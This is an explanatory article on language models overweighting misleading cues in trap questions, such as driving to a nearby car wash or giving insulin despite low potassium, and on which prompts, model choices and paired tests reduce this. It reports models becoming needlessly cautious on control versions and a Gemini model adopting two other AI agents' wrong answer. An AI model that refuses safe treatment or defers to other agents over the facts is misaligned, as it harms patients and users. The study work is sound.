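GPT-OSS-120B is the only model that favoured driving to a car wash 100 metres away, and it did so with all six phrasings of the question. Its curve isn't flat either, and its average shift is smaller than that of Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B got all six phrasings wrong, as did Qwen3-4B, which had by far the largest shift. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking only about two and a half times the probability of driving, so a modest shift was enough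 to reverse its answer.

GPT-OSS-120B's success is fragile for the same reason. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre, the average shift was only 0.5, and the model got two of six phrasings wrong. When it answered HOB's questions in free text, it was right on only 31.7% of attempts at traps where an object had to be present. One answer to a trap question, right or wrong, therefore doesn't show how much the overriding fact influenced the model.

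A flat line is a strict standard, because a careful reader might allow a small chance that the person only wants to look at the car wash, in which case distance would matter. At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B gave walking about 11% of the probability shared by the two answers, which could reflect an occasional reading of that kind. Qwen3.5-27B gave it about 92%, which is too high for that explanation.

The sweeps also measure the answer a model is inclined to give immediately. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and a model could correct its initial preference while doing so. Li and colleagues did not test closed models this way because the method requires the model's output probabilities.

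### Other cues and the size of their effect

The same researchers tested six of the models while varying four other cues. In one test, they varied the price at a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the person needed. In another, they varied how far the person had to carry a large purchase home. The scores still changed with the cue, but the overriding fact changed them much more. Five of the six models chose correctly at every price, and four did at every distance. A model's scores can therefore change with a cue even when its answers are always correct.

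The sweep closest to a word like "fast-acting" varied how much time someone would save by moving a 400- to 600-pound object alone, from one minute to eight hours. Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B favoured moving it alone at every value, while Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B never did. The March version treated the failures as proof that the models had followed a "faster is better" rule. The later version doesn't, because the answers to the control question never switched from one option to the other as the time saved increased, so the sweep can't show how a speed rule normally behaves.

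The sweep for the fourth cue changed the name of a nearby business so that it sounded more and more suited to repairing a tyre. This sweep failed too, because the last name belonged to a petrol station with a car care centre, which might well repair tyres.

The March version also claimed that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal of washing the car. The researchers estimated this by replacing either the phrase about distance or the phrase about the goal, and comparing how much the score changed. The ratio depends heavily on the replacement. For Qwen3-8B, it was 38.2 when the new distance was 100 kilometres, but 7.6 when the phrase became "not far from my home". For GPT-OSS-120B, one replacement made the goal more influential than the distance. The later version uses the ratios only to rank the two influences roughly.

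### Weighing a fact that should settle the answer

In every model, the need to bring the car counted for something, so the claim that a rule tied to the cue decides the answer is too strong for these results. A better summary is that the models treated a requirement as one consideration among others. In symbols, the score behaved roughly like

s ≈ h(distance) + c(goal)

where h falls as the distance grows and c is lower when the person needs the car. A reader who understood the requirement would ignore h whenever the goal was to wash a car.

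Adding up considerations is often the right way to decide. A doctor choosing between two blood pressure drugs weighs cost, side effects and convenience, and no single factor has to determine the choice. But under the guideline, a potassium of 2.8 is enough on its own to delay insulin, however high the glucose is.

A researcher could vary either the glucose or the potassium in the insulin question. Raising the glucose step by step while holding the potassium at 2.8 would make insulin look more urgent, but a model that followed the guideline would give the same answer at every step. The researcher could instead hold the glucose constant and raise the potassium from 2.5 to 5.0. A model that followed the guideline would switch abruptly to insulin at 3.5, one that weighed the potassium would shift gradually, and one that ignored it would not change. This second test would also check the model's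 knowledge, since a switch at 3.3 would suggest it was using the older guideline.

Even the shift in the car wash curves may come from word associations rather than from understanding the requirement. The coffee shop question differs in its words as well as its goal, and words about washing could push answers towards driving because they often appear near mentions of driving in training text. In the March analysis of individual words, words for washing weakly pushed answers towards driving, while "car" and "vehicle" pushed them towards walking. The gift card question from HOB would be a better comparison because it also mentions a car wash. Li and colleagues make claims only about how answers change with the prompt, not about the calculations inside the models.

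### Details that look significant because someone included them

A model may also give weight to a cue because someone chose to mention it, as GPT-4o apparently did with the joke about single-stranded DNA. Similarly, in conversation, a person who asks whether to walk or drive seems to imply that both would work. On this view, the model has misjudged the question's purpose, which is a different mistake from applying a crude rule.

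This explanation fits HOB, whose prompts state the cue and leave out the overriding fact. It works less well for the insulin item, which also states the potassium level. A reader used to exams would wonder why the writer had chosen 2.8, so the assumption that details matter supports option B at least as much as option A.

Models also don't treat every detail as significant. The irrelevant clauses in CORE-100, such as a mention of the couch's fabric cover, changed accuracy on the trap versions by at most 2.3 percentage points for any of the ten models. But those clauses didn't favour the lure, so they can't show how a misleading detail would affect accuracy.

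A broader version of the heuristic claim is that models answer from surface features of any kind. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) found little support for this in competent models. The researchers took 100 MedQA questions and changed the order of the options, the relative length of the right option, or the words the options shared with the question, without changing the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer on 5% or 6% of the questions, depending on the edit, and the weaker Flash-Lite on 9% to 16%.

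They also asked the original questions twice to see how many answers would change anyway. They could not distinguish Flash's changes from this background variation, but Flash-Lite's answers changed more often than the background rate. The repeat runs used a setting that makes answers more random than in the main test, so the comparison could have missed a small effect on Flash. The pattern agrees with the *MedQA-MM* test, in which longer wrong options hurt a small model much more than GPT-5.4.

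On most errands, distance is a good basis for deciding whether to walk or drive, and in many emergencies a drug's speed is a good reason to choose it, but the length of an answer option has no bearing on the patient. A model can learn to ignore superficial cues such as option length and still give too much weight to a consideration that is usually relevant. Social cues can also still mislead it. When two other AI agents gave the same wrong answer, the Gemini model under test adopted it in 15 of 40 cases.

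### Comparison with people

The idea of a heuristic that overrides a relevant fact comes from research on human judgment. In the two-system account popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a fast, automatic process produces an answer, and a slower, effortful one can check and correct it. Someone falls for a trap when the fast process produces a tempting wrong answer and the slow one doesn't correct it.

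Cognitive reflection tests measure how often this happens. One question asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave 471 adults in Britain and America a published test with four such questions and a newly assembled one with four more. People gave the tempting wrong answer 22.8% of the time on the published test and 41.1% on the new one. Many had seen the published questions before, and the researchers estimate that the rate on that test would have been 33.3% if they hadn't.

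They also gave both tests to language models, but each model had to play a person with a stated level of reflection. The figures below come from 150 such roles per model, spread evenly over five levels.

| | Lures on the published test (%) | Lures on the new test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 32.0 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal reasoning | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 20.8 | 13.8 |
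| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Claude Fable 5's rates are close to people's, but they show how it imitates people who make mistakes, not how often it ordinarily makes them itself. The effect of reasoning supports this reading. In the two-system account, more deliberation should lead to fewer lure answers, but Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave many more with reasoning switched on. They probably used the extra text to work out what an unreflective person would say.

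The models' imitation of people was also crude. People's scores on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.36, while in larger runs with 471 roles each, the correlation was 0.88 or higher for all three models whose scores varied. A fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every question correctly, whatever level of reflection its role specified.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never chose these lures, even when role-playing people who would. That might reflect careful reasoning or familiarity with trick questions. Familiarity seems to help people too. On the published test, people chose the lure in 15.7% of answers to questions they had seen before and 34.4% of answers to those they had not. Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on the new test is better evidence of reasoning, though Weatherhead and colleagues note that that test's puzzles may circulate online.

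Models and people also fail different trap questions. Most models in the original car wash test recommended walking, while most people chose to drive. People know the errand from experience, whereas models have only been trained on descriptions of it. A question that separates careful from careless reasoning in one group may therefore reveal little about the other.

The mechanism also differs. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it generates, so it doesn't have a quick route to easy words and a slow route to hard ones. A reasoning trace gives it more steps before the answer, which resembles deliberation, but the model can use those steps to justify the lure as readily as to reject it. "Heuristic" fairly describes the pattern in a model's answers, but that pattern isn't evidence that the model has separate fast and slow systems.

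### What went wrong in o1's 37 errors

Another way to look for heuristics is to read the reasoning traces, as Liu and colleagues did for o1's 37 confirmed errors on MedQA. Two reviewers read the traces in batches of five, independently described each error, and then agreed on a set of categories.

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | 11 | Dwelt on a patient's asbestos exposure and neglected heavy smoking, weight loss and anaemia, which pointed to lung cancer |
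| Therapeutic decision | 11 | Put correcting low blood sugar first and neglected low potassium |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | Chose a blood thinner after a brief stroke-like attack, before the necessary scan of the blood vessels |
| Foundational principle | 6 | Misunderstood what a p-value assumes |

All 11 errors of information synthesis involved giving too much importance to one feature and too little to another, which is the mistake trap questions are designed to provoke. The low potassium case looks similar. But most of the 37 errors don't fit this pattern. They include mistakes about how drugs work, medical ethics and statistics, and the reviewers attributed only one to settling on an answer too early. Following a prominent cue therefore seems to be a common cause of o1's errors on ordinary exam questions, but not the main one.

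The count is reliable only if the reasoning traces reflect what produced the models' answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that they may not. The reviewers also knew that every trace ended in an error, which makes it easy to find a detail that the model should have weighted differently. None of the questions had a control version without the misleading cue. If o1 had kept its diagnosis when the asbestos exposure was removed, that detail could hardly have misled it.

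The error pattern also varied between models. On the same 37 questions, o3-mini was right 49% of the time, GPT-4.5 41% and DeepSeek-R1 38%. Each made three to five information synthesis errors. The comparison with o1 favours these models because the researchers had picked the questions that o1 got wrong.

Liu and colleagues then looked inside a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, a single number usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of separate patterns, called features:

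x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the original list, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The network learns to reconstruct x while keeping nearly all the f values at zero, so that each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on the model's 19th layer, using chat logs and reasoning traces. They ranked the features by how strongly they activated around words typical of reasoning, and two reviewers labelled the top 15 by reading the passages where each activated. One group of features seemed to involve weighting important clinical findings and suppressing distractors.

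The researchers next increased the activity of selected features while the model answered questions, a technique called steering. Moderate steering raised accuracy on MedQA from 56.8% to 59.7%, and stronger steering raised it to 58.9%. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, moderate steering raised accuracy from 70.8% to 73.9%. A smaller gain on a set of Indian entrance exam questions was not statistically significant.

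The gains show that these features affect the answers, but not that their labels are right. Steering also made the reasoning traces longer, and a general push towards more reasoning might have helped without changing how the model weighed distractors. The reported comparison is with the unsteered model, so increasing randomly chosen features by the same amount would be a useful further check.

The match between the feature labels and o1's errors is also indirect, because the features come from a small model that got over 40% of MedQA wrong, while o1 got 5% wrong. A paired trap question would test the labels more directly. If increasing the supposed distractor-suppressing features made the small model hold insulin at a potassium of 2.8 but still start it at 4.4, the label would be much more convincing. If the model held insulin in both cases, the increase would only have made it more cautious.

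## What makes models less likely to follow the cue

Telling a model to check for contraindications might stop it from recommending insulin for the patient with a potassium of 2.8, but it might also make the model withhold insulin from patients who can safely have it. A remedy works only if the model gets more trap versions right without overcorrecting more often on the control versions.

Suppose a model holds the insulin on 80% of attempts at a potassium of 2.8 and on 10% of attempts at 4.4. After a hospital adds an instruction to its prompt, the rates are 95% and 35%. A test with only trap versions would show a gain of 15 percentage points. But needless caution has risen by 25 points, so selectivity, the difference between the two rates, has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. In general,

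ΔS = ΔpA − ΔpR

where ΔpA is the change in the rate of cautious answers on the trap versions and ΔpR is the change on the control versions.

### Three instructions tested on matched pairs

Li and colleagues ran this test on four models using CORE-100, the set of 100 matched everyday scenarios. Before each question, they told the model to do one of three things: think step by step, list the conditions that must be true for the goal to be achieved, or break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The table shows how much each instruction changed a model's selectivity.

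| | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |

Half of the twelve changes are negative. Even if no instruction had any effect, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one of twelve independent tests gave a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Li and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05.

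Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained significant after correction (corrected p = 0.038). Its accuracy on the trap versions rose by 3.3 points and its over-application fell by 0.9 points, a small improvement for a model that was already among the most selective. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the trap versions by 5.4 points, but the resulting loss of selectivity was not significant after correction.

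Listing the conditions raised GPT-5.4's over-application by 4.9 points and its accuracy on the trap versions by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute the small accuracy gain to the model already being near the maximum. But it was still getting 8.4% of its trap answers wrong, nearly all of them in scenarios where an object has to be present, such as the car at the car wash. Listing the conditions ought to correct these errors, but it corrected almost none of them.

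Li and colleagues also tried telling models to imagine that "the most salient resource or place in the prompt" was unavailable and to ask whether the answer would still achieve the goal. They kept this instruction out of the main comparison because it hints at the contrast the test measures. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's over-application rose by 31 points while its accuracy on the trap versions barely changed, so a test with only trap versions would have missed this increase. A medical version, such as "imagine that the patient cannot have this drug", might make a model withhold insulin at any potassium level.

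These results cover only one wording of each instruction. The models also kept their default reasoning settings, so the experiment does not show how allowing more or less reasoning would affect the results. The instruction to "think step by step" may have added little for a model like DeepSeek R1, which writes a reasoning trace without being told to.

### A nine-point gain on the larger test

The instruction to list the conditions had looked much more effective on HOB, the larger and less closely matched set. In these HOB results, a question counted as right only if all ten attempts were right. The first column of figures covers all 500 prompts, including variants with weaker cues or more explicit facts.

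| | All prompts (%) | Trap versions (%) | Control versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4, listing conditions | 74.8 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 | 66.9 | 28.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout, listing conditions | 57.8 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 | 84.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, listing conditions | 74.8 | 84.5 | 61.7 |

With the instruction, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by 6.6 points, but its score on the trap versions, which the instruction was meant to improve, fell by 9.9 points. The overall gain came from the control versions, where its score doubled. The instruction seems to have made the model less cautious in general.

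Even so, the average of Llama's trap and control scores rose from 47.7% to 57.6%, so the instruction would be a success by a measure that weights the two errors equally. If the same thing happened with drugs, more patients would receive a drug unsafe for them.

GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question in HOB, so extra caution alone can't explain its 9-point gain. Li and colleagues can't say why the gain did not carry over to CORE-100, because the two tests differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring. Scoring could explain part of the difference, since HOB gives credit only when all ten attempts are right, while CORE-100 averages over attempts. A model that is right on 95% of attempts at a question will get all ten right about 60% of the time, and one that is right on 99% will do so about 90% of the time. An instruction that makes answers slightly more consistent can therefore produce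 a large gain on HOB and hardly any on CORE-100.

### A prompt that worked only by itself

Two studies of the car wash question reported that a prompt had a much larger effect. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six conditions. With no extra instructions, the model never chose driving. When a short prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result (STAR, a method for answering interview questions), it chose driving 17 of 20 times.

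The task step seems to have mattered most. The model had described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, it generates the rest of its answer with that requirement in its context.

In another condition, the model instead received a user profile that listed the user's car as parked in the driveway. It chose driving only 6 times out of 20. The profile gave the car's location, but the model still had to work out why that mattered. The problem is similar when a patient's chart gives a potassium value without the rule about insulin.

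A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the same STAR instructions into the full prompt of an interview coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. With the original ten-line prompt, it chose driving in all 100 attempts of a larger check.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. One answer began with "Short answer: Walk", then reasoned correctly through the four steps, recognised that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by removing or moving those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words, and either instruction could have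 lowered its score.

The order of answer and reasoning may have affected results on CORE-100 too. Its questions required the choice on the first line, so a model that wrote no reasoning trace would have had to choose before listing any conditions. This might be one reason the instructions had so little effect there.

Neither of Jo's studies included a control version, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that always starts with "get the car to the car wash" might recommend driving for that errand as well. The follow-up also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the STAR instructions, so its perfect score doesn't show how much they contributed. For medicine, the studies suggest testing instructions in the finished product. Many hospital systems would want the recommendation at the top of the answer, and an instruction to check the patient's blood results might work in a short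 test prompt but fail in that format.

### Warnings about misleading experts

Medical studies have mostly tested remedies against misleading opinions rather than true cue words. A team led by Dietrich (2026) gave ten models 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board exam, half of them with an image. Each question appeared without a misleading prompt and with each of three kinds. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the average scores:

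| | Text questions (%) | Image questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading prompt | 84.8 | 59.5 |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7 | 14.6 |
| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7 | 15.1 |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4 | 19.9 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Scores on image questions fell below that, which suggests the prompts steered models towards particular wrong options. Of the three, the misleading fact is the most similar to the cue in a trap question, and it did the least harm.

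The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, a "bias audit", they told the model to identify and disregard potentially misleading cues before answering. In the second, they showed it one example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer and told it to avoid the same mistake. According to Dietrich's abstract, the audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, and the example raised it by 4.0 and 24.9.

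Neither the audit nor the example restored the original accuracy. If the gains are averages over the three misleading prompts, the audit recovered about 47% of the lost accuracy on text questions and 37% on image questions, while the example recovered about 34% and 58%, respectively.

The abstract and RSNA's article report these gains only for misleading prompts, not for questions without a cue or questions where the expert was right. A model that learned to ignore every expert would do well on this test but badly in a hospital, where a radiologist's opinion is usually worth considering. The audit also helps little with a word like "rapid-acting", which accurately describes the drug.

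### Patients who have already made up their minds

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used a setup closer to an ordinary trap question. They turned 1,273 MedQA exam questions into conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the patient. The patient described the case neutrally in the standard version, but in the biased version believed one of the wrong options and emphasised whatever supported it. The facts against that option stayed in the conversation, so it was still possible to find the right answer. After three rounds, the model chose an option.

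The study tested six older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and the biased patient lowered their accuracy by 7 to 39 points. Three instructions brought only modest help:

- Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients for all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.
- Telling it to look for bias in what the patient said changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points.
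- Telling it to separate objective facts from subjective statements changed accuracy by between −7.0 and +2.5 points, and made four of the six models worse.

Zuo and colleagues report these figures only for biased patients, so the instructions might have lowered accuracy with ordinary ones. They also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. This did not protect the models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy with biased patients fell by a further 13.3 points. Less randomness makes a model choose its most probable answer more often, which doesn't help if the patient has already made the wrong answer the most probable one.

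As their main remedy, Zuo and colleagues split the work between two models. The original model talked to the patient, and o1-mini, a model designed for reasoning, read the conversation and chose the answer. The researchers named the two parts after the fast and slow systems in theories of human thinking, and tested the arrangement with both kinds of patient. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| | Standard patient, one model | Biased patient, one model | Standard patient, o1-mini decides | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
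|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

With biased patients, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues describe this as recovering up to 139% of the accuracy lost to bias. That figure exceeds 100% because it includes o1-mini's greater accuracy with or without a biased patient.

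A better measure of resistance is how much accuracy still drops when the patient is biased. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this drop shrank from 39.0 points to 14.8 when o1-mini made the decision, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro it shrank from 7.0 to 5.5. For GPT-4o, it grew from 8.5 to 12.4. The arrangement reduced the effect of the patient's belief for five of the six models, but the recovery figures overstate the reduction.

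It is also unclear whether the improvement came from splitting the work. When o1-mini handled the whole consultation, it scored 87.2% with standard patients and 85.1% with biased ones, better than any of the combinations. The simplest explanation is that a stronger model made the final decision. The weaker model's half of the conversation may even have lowered accuracy, because it could reinforce the patient's theory and fail to ask about alternatives. Zuo and colleagues still think the split is useful because they consider o1-mini slower, more expensive and less suited to conversation.

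The standard patients are a useful check that the arrangement does not harm ordinary consultations, but they are only partial controls because they hold no opinion. A matching control would have a patient who is just as insistent but correct. Without one, a model could score well by distrusting everything patients believe about their illness.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Another common suggestion is to have the model review its work. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* They had each model reason step by step and choose an answer, then gave it back its reasoning and told it to look for factual errors or flaws in logic. The model could revise its answer up to ten times.

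| | GPT-4o, before (%) | GPT-4o, after (%) | GPT-4o-mini, before (%) | GPT-4o-mini, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.8 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| HeadQA | 91.4 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 |

The changes are small in both directions. GPT-4o's score on HeadQA, a set of Spanish exam questions, fell by two questions out of 244. In more than 85% of cases, GPT-4o approved its first answer unchanged. More rounds of review did not reliably help.

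Zhan and colleagues used ordinary exam questions without trap or control versions, so their results don't show how review affects cue-following. Review may help little, because if the first answer argues for insulin without mentioning the potassium, the reviewer receives an argument with the same omission.

Asking a question that points to the problem works much better. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 told Jo's imaginary user to walk, the next message asked how the car would get washed. The model then corrected itself in 95% to 100% of attempts in the three conditions without the STAR instructions. But that question almost reveals the answer, and a doctor who knew to ask "What about her potassium?" would not need the model to notice the potassium problem.

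### Measures for a system that helps choose drugs

The strongest evidence is for the choice of model. On CORE-100, the most successful instruction raised selectivity by 0.04, while the most and least selective models differed by 0.47. In the consultation study, o1-mini lost 2.1 points when patients were biased, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 39. These comparisons involve everyday decisions and older models, so a hospital can't assume that models would rank the same way on drug questions. Even the best model on MedPIC-Bench, the paired test of drug safety, got both answers right in fewer than half of the pairs.

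A system could also look up the drug's label and add the relevant warnings to the question. There is good evidence that stating the overriding fact helps when a model would otherwise miss it. When the fact was stated, all ten models tested on CORE-100 chose the right option in at least 95% of their answers, including Llama 4 Scout, which was right in only 80% without it. The evidence for real labels is weaker, since Rayeed and colleagues found only a small overall gain from adding them. The search also has to cover more than the label's "Contraindications" section.

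None of these label experiments used a control version. A label lists many warnings that don't apply to a given patient, and a model that reads about low potassium might also withhold insulin when potassium is 4.4. Models on MedPIC-Bench often made a similar mistake, keeping a familiar warning after the patient's details had made it irrelevant. When a rule has a numeric threshold, ordinary software could do the check, for example by comparing the latest potassium result with 3.5 before anyone acts on the model's advice, so that the check doesn't depend on the model noticing the value.

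Letting the model decline every option is worthwhile when all of them may be unsafe, as in the question that offers four insulin doses. *Knowing When to Abstain* found that models abstain more often when given an explicit option to do so, but GPT-6 Sol rarely used one even when a question had no answer. No study described here has measured whether such an option reduces harmful drug choices without making models decline safe ones, so a hospital that adds one should count both kinds of error.

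Paired testing can show whether the other measures improve a model, though it doesn't improve one by itself. In a commentary on the radiology study, described by RSNA, the AI researcher Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh recommends deliberately misleading tests and answers grounded in retrieved sources. The study did not test whether either measure makes a system safer. The case for pairing the tests is stronger, because Llama 4 Scout's loss on the trap versions did not show in its overall score on HOB, and the damage to DeepSeek R1 on CORE-100 would not have shown in a test with only trap versions.

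For drug choice, clinicians would write the pairs from current guidelines and run them through the finished product, with its full prompt and any label search switched on. They would repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changed, because Jo's coaching prompt had grown through a series of additions that were each reasonable on their own. They would also need enough pairs. With 100 scenarios, Li and colleagues could measure a change in GPT-5.4's selectivity to within about 0.04. The margin would be about twice as wide with 25 pairs, too wide to detect an effect as small as that of the one instruction that worked.
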